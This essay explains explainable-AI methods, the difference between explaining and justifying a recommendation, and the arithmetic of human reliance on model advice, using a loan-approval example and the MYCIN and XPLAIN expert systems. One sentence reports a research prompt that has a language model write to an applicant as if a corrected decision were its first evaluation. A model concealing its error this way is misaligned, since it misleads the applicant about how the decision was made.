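# Does Understanding How an AI Model Works Help People Judge Its Recommendations?

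## People deciding with advice from a model

In an AI-advised decision, an AI model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. The model is a program that has learned, usually from records of past cases, to turn a description of a new case into an output such as a score, a label or a piece of text. Doctors get such advice on diagnoses, judges on whether to detain a defendant before trial, and bank staff on whether to lend. Besides thinking about the case, the person has to think about how far to trust the recommendation. Developers often attach an explanation to help with this, and researchers in the field of explainable AI design such explanations and test them on people.

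*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes deciding with a model's advice as a two-step process. The model produces a recommendation for one case, possibly with an explanation. The person then decides, using the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Researchers often study this process with bank lending decisions, which make a good example because the facts of a case fit on one screen.

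### One loan application

A loan officer opens an application. The applicant earns £30,000 a year, her debts come to 40% of her income, and she has made two late payments in the past two years. This example uses only three facts to keep the arithmetic short; the loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) has eleven. The officer also sees the score from the bank's model, 38 out of 100. The bank's cut-off is 50, so the recommendation is to reject. Some interfaces show more. The one that Cau and Spano (2025) built for a loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* also gives the model's confidence in the current prediction and its accuracy on test cases, about 83%. The explanation appears below all this.

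The officer may know things that the model never receives. Suppose the file includes a note that the applicant moved to a better-paid job last month. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) lists a recent job change and temporary financial hardship among the exceptional circumstances that a loan officer should consider before approving or overriding a recommendation. The officer weighs the note, the score and the explanation, and approves or refuses the loan.

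In many studies, people first decide alone, then see the model's advice and can change their minds. In others, they see the advice from the start.

### What the explanation can look like

Suppose the bank's model is simple enough to write on one line:

score = 40 + 1 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 0.5 × debts (as a percentage of income) − 6 × late payments

For this applicant, that gives 40 + 30 − 20 − 12 = 38. Lenders have used models not much more complicated than this. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability.

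A *feature importance* explanation shows the officer how much each fact pushed the score up or down from a starting point, often the average applicant's score. Say the average applicant earns £40,000, owes 30% of income and has one late payment, which gives a score of 40 + 40 − 15 − 6 = 59. Each fact's contribution is its difference from the average, multiplied by its weight in the formula.

| Fact | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
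|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 30 | 40 | +1 | −10 |
| Debts (% of income) | 40 | 30 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −6 | −6 |

The contributions add up to −21, the gap between 59 and 38. On the screen they would probably appear as three bars, with income the longest.

Most current models have no formula that people could read this way. Cau and Spano's model is a random forest, which pools the outputs of a hundred decision trees. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, use a neural network to score requests for a higher credit-card limit. Separate software has to estimate the contributions for such models. Both teams use a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it, much as the table does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced an older method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered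 copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves for cases close to this applicant's and may be badly wrong for a different applicant.

*Similar past examples* work differently, since the officer sees other people's applications instead of weights. Cau and Spano's interface picks the three applications in the training data that lie closest to the current one, highlights where they differ from it, and gives the model's prediction for each. Here the three might be:

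- £31,000 income, debts at 42%, two late payments: reject
- £29,000 income, debts at 35%, three late payments: reject
- £34,000 income, debts at 36%, one late payment: approve

The applicant therefore falls just short of approval. "Reject" and "approve" are again outputs of the model, and the list doesn't show whether anyone repaid.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change in the facts that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. With the formula above, the applicant would have reached the cut-off with any one of an income of £42,000, no late payments, or debts at 16% of income, everything else being equal. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would change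 the output, but they accept that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one. Software can find counterfactuals by changing the inputs and observing the output, without looking inside the model. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) has a version for approved applicants, which answers the question "How much was I accepted by?" The average applicant above was accepted by a margin of £9,000 in income.

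Interfaces sometimes show a rule instead, such as "reject if income is under £35,000, debts are over 30% of income and there are at least two late payments". Alongside the rule, they usually show how reliably it predicts the model's output and how many cases it covers.

Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, can explain their recommendations in prose. A *written rationale* for this case might read: "I recommend declining. Existing debts already take up a large part of a modest income, and two late payments suggest that the budget is under strain." The tone depends on the instructions. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for a polite, jargon-free message to the applicant, with the main reasons for a refusal and some practical steps for next time.

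A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination in automated decisions, includes a loan task in which one version of the prompt tells the model to decide directly and another tells it to reason first about qualifications, risks and fit. With the second prompt, the officer would see the model go through income, debts and late payments one at a time before it reaches "reject". This can look just like a rationale written after the decision. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, obtain rationales of that kind by asking a model to justify an answer it has already given, without changing it. Such a rationale cannot have influenced the answer, whereas reasoning written before the answer may have.

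### What an explanation conveys about the model

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), lists scope as one of several ways to sort explanations. A *local* explanation, such as the table of contributions or a counterfactual, covers a single output. A *global* explanation describes the whole model, and the one-line formula does this completely for the bank's model. A global explanation of a large neural network has to leave out nearly everything, which is partly why studies of AI-advised decisions mostly use local ones.

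An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes the process that produced the output. The table is faithful because it shows the model's own arithmetic. A rationale saying that the applicant has not been in her job long enough might well sound sensible to an experienced banker, but it would be unfaithful, because the formula has no term for time in a job. An explanation can also be partly faithful. SHAP and LIME produce approximations, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can hardly be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. Instructions can also make an explanation less faithful. One prompt in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* instructs a language model to redo a loan decision that it got wrong and to write the applicant a message that reads like a first evaluation.

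*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The bank's formula meets that standard, unlike a neural network with millions of parameters. The looser sense requires only correct predictions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted the looser sense for its explainable-AI programme, defining simulatability as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

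*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts what the output would be if some of the facts were different. An officer who knows the formula can easily do both. For an applicant with £45,000, debts at 20% and three late payments, he can work out 40 + 45 − 10 − 18 = 57 and correctly predict that the model will recommend approval, but the applicant may still default.

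### Accepting and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept it or reject it. That makes four outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Over-reliance* means accepting advice that one should reject. The officer over-relies if he turns down an applicant because her score was 38 when she would have repaid the loan. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that one should accept. He under-relies if he approves the loan against the recommendation and she defaults. A bank sees only part of this table, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so researchers use old cases with known outcomes. The table grades each choice by how things turned out, but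 Fok and Weld would rather grade it by what one could have expected beforehand.

*Complementary performance* means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Suppose that out of 100 applications the model is right on 80 and the officer, working alone, on 70. If he accepts every recommendation, the pair gets 80 right, which is better than his own result but no better than the model's. To beat the model, he has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Say he rejects 15 recommendations, 10 of them wrong and 5 right. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields a right one, so the pair gets 80 + 10 − 5 = 85 right. If he instead rejects 5 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, the pair gets 75 right, which is worse than the model alone.

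### The assumption behind explanations

So the officer needs a way to tell which recommendations to reject. Explanations are meant to provide one, on the assumption that people who see how a model works can tell when to follow it. This seems plausible in the loan case, where the officer sees that low income lowered the score most, remembers the note about the better-paid job, and so has a reason to doubt the score of 38.

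Designers liked the idea because it uses what people already know. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people usually have knowledge of their field and can accept or reject a prediction "if they understand the reasoning behind it". Their example is a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu. Lawmakers saw the idea as a way to keep opaque systems answerable to the people using them. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act separately requires human oversight, and Recital 72 links understanding how a system works with informed decisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the transparency requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring.

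Does understanding how a model works actually help people tell its good recommendations from its bad ones? Where it doesn't, what would?

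## Explaining what a model did and justifying its advice

A loan officer who asks why the bank's model recommended rejecting the applicant may want to know what produced the score of 38. The bank's formula is all he needs for that. Or he may want to know why refusing her would be the right decision, which requires facts about lending, for example that borrowers have to repay from the income left after rent and existing debts, or that people who have paid late before often do so again. The formula contains no such facts. It subtracts six points for each late payment, and would do so even if late payments had nothing to do with repaying a loan.

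Someone who can account for a model's score has *mechanism knowledge*, which is knowledge of how a model turns inputs into outputs, in general or in one case. A *justification* gives reasons, based on facts about the task, why a recommendation is good. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between an explanation, which describes the process that led to a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons for finding the decision acceptable. The paper counts a justification as successful when it convinces the person who receives it. An officer deciding whether to follow advice needs more than a convincing justification, because people sometimes accept bad reasons. People who want to challenge a decision also need justifications. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision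 Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. A *motivating* reason is what moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason is what counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this distinction in *Justifiability and AI* to argue that justification matters more than explanation. Their example is a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. This explains why he gave blood, but it doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Courts already use this distinction. An appeal judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave and doesn't usually try to find out what really swayed her.

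A well-justified recommendation can still be wrong. The bank may have good reasons to refuse an applicant who would have repaid. Checking whether a particular recommendation is correct is a third task, *verification*, which sometimes requires neither a mechanism nor a justification.

### The digitalis adviser

Computer scientists faced this problem well before most computer-generated advice came from machine learning. In the 1970s they built *expert systems*, programs whose rules people wrote by hand, usually with help from specialists. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an expert system at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a group of heart drugs. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) examined what information the program could and could not give a doctor about its advice.

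Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is not much larger than a useful one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The program therefore asked the doctor for facts about the patient and lowered the dose if it found signs of sensitivity. One such sign is a high level of calcium in the blood. Asked how it checked for this, the program displayed its steps, which in plainer words were:

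1. See whether the calcium level is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously.
2. If so, set the reduction factor for high calcium to 0.75 and add high calcium to the reasons for reduction.
3. Otherwise, set the factor to 1.00 and remove high calcium from the reasons for reduction.

The software produced this account by translating the program's code into English, so it is about as faithful as an explanation can be. A doctor who read it could predict that a calcium level of 12 would cut the dose by a quarter.

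The account leaves out why it makes sense to lower the dose. A small area of the heart, the sinoatrial node, normally sets the pace. Other parts of the heart can take over this job, and their tendency to do so is called *automaticity*. Digitalis and high calcium both increase automaticity. When several areas set the pace at once, the heart is more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm such as ventricular fibrillation. A patient with high calcium already has some of this risk before taking the drug, so a lower dose is reasonable. The program's list of "reasons of reduction" only records the term for high calcium, with no information about how it affects the heart.

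The programmer needed to know about automaticity to write the rule, but the program could run without that knowledge. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Users did ask for the missing reasons. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, which the program could have answered from its code. Another asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. When a user typed "why?" after a question about calcium, it displayed only its current goals: to begin therapy, to check sensitivities and to check sensitivity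 due to calcium. Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors want a justification.

### How XPLAIN recovered the reasons

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the adviser from medical knowledge and keep a record of how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts about causes, the kind that medical students learn from textbooks: high calcium increases automaticity, low potassium does too, and increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation. These facts don't tell anyone what to do. The *domain principles* held methods for doing things. The principle for anticipating toxicity, as Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sets it out, has three parts:

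- **Goal:** anticipate the toxic effects of a drug.
- **Rationale:** look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise leave it alone.

XPLAIN searched the domain model for anything that fitted the rationale. High calcium and low potassium both fitted, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can digitalis. XPLAIN then put each finding into the method, which produced one rule to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high and another to reduce it if potassium is low. It also stored the facts that had made each finding fit, which the old program lacked. A doctor who asked why the new program needed the potassium level would read that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity.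 The answer for calcium was shorter and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

This justifies lowering the dose, but not the size of the reduction. The causal links in the domain model had no numbers attached, and XPLAIN asked the developer for any number the program needed. In the 1983 examples, the calcium factor is 0.8 instead of 0.75 and the threshold is 11 instead of 10, but the justification is the same. A doctor might well want to know why the dose is cut by a fifth and not a quarter, since the drug is so easy to overdose on, and XPLAIN could only have shown the formula.

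### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN, an expert system from the same period, helped doctors identify infections and choose antibiotics. Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that its explanations helped much less than he had expected. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* uses a rule about steroids to show what was missing. The rule applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or, with a still lower number, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers look like probabilities, but they also reflect how important it is to consider each organism when choosing a treatment.

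A user could type WHY whenever MYCIN asked a question. In Clancey's example, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY, and MYCIN replies that this will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The user types WHY again, and MYCIN replies that this will show whether the patient has received steroids. After a third WHY, MYCIN displays the steroids rule and says it is trying to determine which organisms are causing the infection.

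Each reply gives the rule that needs the fact and the conclusion the rule would reach. This is useful for a user who wonders whether a question is worth answering. But however many times the user asked WHY, MYCIN couldn't explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*. It also couldn't explain why it established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. Some of its behaviour had no justification. For example, it considered alcoholism before steroids because it tried the rules in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in.

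Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- **Strategic knowledge** is the plan for tackling the problem. Here, the plan is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes, such as weakened defences.
- **Structural knowledge** consists of the categories that connect the plan to particular rules. Taking steroids is one way of becoming a compromised host, and *E. coli* belongs to a group of bacteria that are unusual causes of meningitis.
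- **Support knowledge** is the reason why the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

A doctor needs support knowledge to judge the conclusion about *E. coli*. Strategic knowledge justifies the order of the questions, which matters to a student learning how to diagnose. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the study, looked at six other programs, for tasks from chemical analysis to understanding speech. The six included NEOMYCIN, Clancey's replacement for MYCIN, and none contained support knowledge.

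### Knowing when to break a rule

Another of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In 1975 Clancey wrote an essay on why he found this rule hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but, as he later put it, "I couldn't understand why the rule was correct." The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule protects a child's appearance, and that the drug may have to be prescribed anyway if the infection might kill the child. Someone who knew only the rule would have no grounds for making this exception.

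Swartout gives a similar example. Suppose that at eleven at night the digitalis adviser recommends waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 mg. Following the advice exactly would mean waking the patient at two. But digitalis stays in the body for a long time and a few hours make little difference, so a doctor who knows this would give the dose earlier and let the patient sleep.

Sometimes circumstances change and the rules no longer cover them. Unusual winds once carried *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, to people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients usually caught it. Clancey says such a case "violates all the rules", but a doctor who understands how an infection reaches the body can still make sense of it.

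These examples make a good case that justifications help people spot exceptions, though neither Clancey nor Swartout tested whether doctors who had the justifications made better decisions. Clancey also found that doctors often manage without justifications. When asked to justify rules they followed and believed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. A good rule can also have a false justification. Teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but the sign remains useful.

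In the original work, Clancey thought of justifications as objective records of why a rule is correct. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he thought that people could find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He now preferred the term "design rationale", meaning a record of what was wrong with the previous version of a model, given how people had used it. The tetracycline rule partly supports his view, since the harm to the teeth is a good reason to withhold the drug in most cases but a poor one when the child's life is in danger. A doctor therefore has to weigh a justification against the case at hand and can't treat it as proof.

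### Four things a user may know

The officer in the loan example can draw on four kinds of knowledge, and he may have any of them without the others.

| Knowledge of | Example | What it lets him do |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Each late payment takes off six points | Predict the score |
| The model's failure pattern | The model approves too many applicants of a certain kind who later default | Look harder at those approvals |
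| The task | A better-paid job makes a loan easier to repay | Weigh the reasons for and against lending |
| His own ability | He is right about 70 applications in 100, and fewer when the applicant is self-employed | Decide when to back his own judgement |

A *failure pattern* is the kind of case in which a model tends to be wrong. Readers can easily confuse it with the mechanism because developers may describe both in the same message. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of an explanation, written for the developers of a loan model, that lists how much each fact contributed to a refusal and then adds that the false negative rate "remains high for applicants under 30 with low but stable income". In a model that predicts default, a false negative is a borrower whom the model rates as safe but who then defaults. The warning therefore gives a loan officer reason to doubt approvals in this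 group, but not refusals. The officer could use it without knowing how the model works, and even the whole formula might not reveal the problem, because finding it takes a record of who repaid.

Some people call a model's decisions justified when the model has a good record. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* does so, noting that doctors and patients often care less about a model's parameters than about whether it has been adequately tested and behaves reliably. A good record is a reason to follow a model. Babic and colleagues compare it to the evidence for paracetamol, which people trust although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. But a record covers many cases at once, so it doesn't give the officer a reason for refusing this particular applicant or help in deciding whether she is an exception.

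Clancey came to think that students should learn about failures directly. In the 1993 notes, he writes that if he had held his later views in 1975, he would have shown medical students what MYCIN could do, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it couldn't handle and explain why it failed. Students would have learned where MYCIN tended to fail by finding the cases, and they would have needed to know some medicine and something about the program to explain the failures.

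To judge a model's advice, people need some idea of their own ability as well as where the model fails. Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 in 100 applications overall but only 60 in 100 from self-employed people. An officer who hears this may decide to ignore the model for these applicants. If he gets only 55 in 100 right by himself, he will make the bank's results worse. He can learn about the model's weaknesses and his own from past cases with known outcomes, but not from the formula.

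### Three hard cases

The distinction is easy to draw for the calcium rule but harder in other cases. For that rule, the code and the medical rationale were both clear, and the explanation left out only the medical rationale.

**A clearly explained rule can still rest on a mistake.** The old digitalis adviser treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as another condition that makes the heart more sensitive to the drug. Its explanation for a patient with myxedema showed each step, including a reduction factor of 0.67, so a doctor could have followed it and predicted the dose correctly. Swartout discovered the mistake only when he tried to fit the rule into XPLAIN, which would combine reductions only for conditions whose effects on the heart add up. Myxedema didn't meet that requirement, so he went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the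 kidneys, causing the drug to build up in the body. The program should have accounted for this when calculating how fast the patient gets rid of the drug, though a lower dose may have been sensible anyway.

People can sometimes spot a fault in a clear rule by reading it, but only if they know the relevant facts about the task. Babic and colleagues imagine a fully transparent formula for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who reads the formula will object, because they already know that a car has no bearing on who should get a kidney. The myxedema rule was just as open to inspection, but a doctor who shared the programmer's mistaken belief would have found nothing wrong with it.

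When a model follows the accepted method, describing its mechanism may largely justify its result. Some of MYCIN's rules were true by definition. One said that if a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs that drug poorly, the patient has not received it adequately. Clancey notes that stating the definition is enough to explain such a rule. Rules about causes, such as the one on steroids, need much more explanation.

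Lending has rules that come close to this. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant because her debts exceed 45% of her income, the limit in its credit policy, which follows a national regulation. If the officer's job is to apply the policy, then showing that the system compared her debts with the limit correctly also shows that the refusal was right. The applicant objects that she has just got a permanent job, which raises her income. The lender answers that the regulation exists to prevent people from taking on too much debt and that everyone has to meet the same standard. This defends the refusal as a correct use of the rule but doesn't address whether she would have repaid. An officer whose job is to predict repayment needs other reasons, so how closely explanation and justification coincide depends on the task. The justification also relies on the authority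 of the regulation, which the officer has to know about from a source other than the model.

Somebody once knew why the digitalis adviser lowered the dose for high calcium, and XPLAIN preserved that knowledge. Training a neural network adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs fit past records. Nobody has to know why late payments matter for this to work, so there may never have been a set of reasons to recover. Even for programs that people had written, Swartout doubted that it would be practical to work back from the finished code to the reasons. Doing so would take about as much medical knowledge as writing the program from scratch, and the same code might fit more than one set of reasons.

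Both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues have defended the view that current explanation methods can nevertheless reveal a model's reasons. Graff argues against this view in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Babic and colleagues are also sceptical. They argue that methods like SHAP and LIME seem to offer the motivating reasons behind an output but only approximate the model's calculation, and that such an approximation isn't a moral or practical reason for a decision. They seem right about justification, since even a perfectly accurate table of contributions would show the officer only that low income lowered the score by ten points.

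People can still justify decisions they make with a network's help. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that what matters is being able to explain the decision, and that people can do this with opaque systems as long as they do more than check the outputs. The officer can give his own reasons for refusing a loan, and a language model can suggest some. Even the unfaithful rationale, that the applicant has not been in her job long enough, may contain a good reason. The officer can check by looking into how long she has been there and how much that matters for repayment. He should also notice that she moved to a better-paid job last month, which supports granting the loan. He could know every number in the model and still not know which consideration should count for more, because that is a question about lending.

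## What appropriate reliance requires

Researchers usually grade reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, which Fok and Weld call *outcome-graded* reliance. They object that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and that luck affects the grade. They ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly.

They also object that identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose a loan officer approves two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, as the model recommends. One repays and the other defaults. The officer is then graded as having relied appropriately on the first recommendation and over-relied on the second, although he had no way of telling the applicants apart.

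Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when you expect the model to do better than you would and rejecting it otherwise. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time, it is clearly sensible for the person to follow the model when unsure, even in the one case in 100,000 that the model gets wrong.

The objections matter most for single decisions. Over thousands of cases luck tends to even out, so the share of wrong advice that people reject is still useful to know. But people can't be expected to reject all wrong advice in lending, where some borrowers default because of events no one could have predicted from the file.

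### What the expectation can rest on

The officer could go by past performance alone and follow the model every time if it has been right more often than he has. This is a reasonable policy, but to do better than the model he has to treat some cases differently from others. Fok and Weld compare such selective reliance to photographers who normally leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong.

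The officer can also use the recommendation itself to decide when to rely on the model. If the bank's model hardly ever approves someone who then defaults, but often refuses people who would have repaid, he can accept its approvals and spend his time on the refusals. Fok and Weld think the model's explanation rarely adds anything unless it lets him check the answer.

A person can follow a strategy faithfully and still get poor results if the expectation behind it is mistaken. An officer who overrates himself will override the model too often. Even a correct expectation leaves open how much he should have read. If he never opens the files, he may be right to expect the model to do better than he would. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares people's decisions with the best anyone could have made with the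 information available at the time. By that standard, the officer is at fault if he refuses the applicant because he didn't read the note about her better-paid job.

### Avery and Blake

Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. In an example of Fok and Weld's, Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 classes with help from a model that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right on 80% of the images and Blake on 50%. The model's explanations happen to be so good that both of them can always tell whether its answer is correct. They accept the answer when it is and work out their own when it isn't. If they do as well on the images that the model gets wrong as on the rest, their results are:

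- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Avery and Blake both accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice, so their outcome-graded reliance is equally good. But Avery is right on 82% of the images and Blake on only 55%, because Blake often replaces the model's wrong answer with another wrong answer. These rejections still count as appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should either use the strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance", and that overall performance is a better goal.

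### When rejecting advice pays

Decisions with only two possible answers are simpler, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. We can then calculate exactly how good a person has to be at spotting wrong advice before overriding a model is worthwhile.

Say the advice is right with probability *p*. The user accepts right advice with probability *a* and rejects wrong advice with probability *c*. There are two ways to end up with a correct decision, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so

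accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

A user who always accepts the advice is right with probability *p*. Picking and choosing is better only if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* > *p*

Subtracting *pa* from both sides gives (1 − *p*)*c* > *p*(1 − *a*), and dividing by (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) gives the break-even condition:

*c* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side is how many times more likely the user is to reject advice when it is wrong than when it is right. The right side is the odds that the advice is right.

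For a model that is right 80% of the time, the odds of a right recommendation are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Suppose the officer rejects half of its wrong recommendations and one in sixteen of its right ones. He is then eight times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, which is above four. He gets 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 85% of applications right.

Now the bank buys a better model, which is right 95% of the time, and the odds rise to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The officer is as good at spotting mistakes as before, so his ratio is still eight. But he now gets 0.95 × 0.9375 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 91.6% of decisions right. Accepting every recommendation would get 95% right, so his review, which used to improve the bank's decisions, now makes them worse.

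This happens because the new model makes fewer mistakes for the officer to catch. In 1,000 applications, the old model made 200 mistakes. The officer caught 100 of them and wrongly rejected 50 good recommendations. The new model makes only 50 mistakes, of which he catches 25, and he wrongly rejects about 59 good recommendations. The share of his overrides that are right therefore falls from two in three to about three in ten.

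The next table shows how many mistakes a user can afford to make if he catches half of the model's.

| Model is right | Ratio needed | Wrong advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | Right advice rejected must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 150 of 300 | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| 80% | 4 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 9 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 19 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
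| 99% | 99 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

The same arithmetic applies to a single reason to doubt a recommendation. Suppose a note about a better-paid job is eight times as common in the files of applicants the model is wrong to recommend refusing as in the files of those it is right to recommend refusing. If the model is right on 80% of its refusals, a refusal with such a note in the file is more likely than not a mistake. If it is right on 95%, the refusal is still probably correct, and the officer should overrule it only if he has another reason to doubt it.

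People may still be able to improve on very accurate models by overriding them. A better model might make stranger mistakes that are easier to notice, which would raise the officer's ratio along with the bar. Whether that happens depends on the model and the task.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting to prove two related results. A user who can't tell right advice from wrong can never be expected to beat a model that does better than chance. If the model is right 70% of the time, for instance, someone who rejects 30% of its recommendations at random will be right in only 58% of cases. A user also has to follow a minimum share of recommendations to have any hope of beating the model. This minimum is 40% when the model is right 70% of the time and 80% when it is right 90% of the time. Below it, the user will reject too many right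 answers, even after catching every wrong one.

The break-even condition compares the user only with the model, but an officer who gets 82% right with help from an 80% model has gained nothing if he would have got 85% right alone. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In an example from Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one unnecessarily. Suppose a forecast of no rain is right 60% of the time. Leaving the umbrella at home then loses 0.4 × 100 = 40 points on average, and taking it loses 0.6 × 50 = 30. The better choice is to take it, which means rejecting advice that is more likely right than wrong. Banks are often in this position when a model recommends approving a loan, since a default usually costs more than a good loan earns.

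### How researchers measure it

Researchers have no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by what people did and found three different views of what it is.

Accuracy alone does not show whether people rely on a model appropriately. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that is right on 70 of 100 cases. People who see its recommendations without an explanation follow half of them at random and get 50 cases right. With one kind of explanation, people follow only 30 recommendations, all of them right, and reject the other 40 right ones along with all 30 wrong ones. With another kind, people follow 90 recommendations, including all 30 wrong ones, and reject 10 right ones. Both groups get 60 cases right, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would call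 the two explanations equally good, even though one group rejected all the wrong advice and the other accepted all of it.

Counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice solves this problem but leaves another. A person who agrees with right advice may simply have had the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and leave out the cases where the two agree. They then calculate two numbers:

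- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share where the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share where the person stuck to the right answer.

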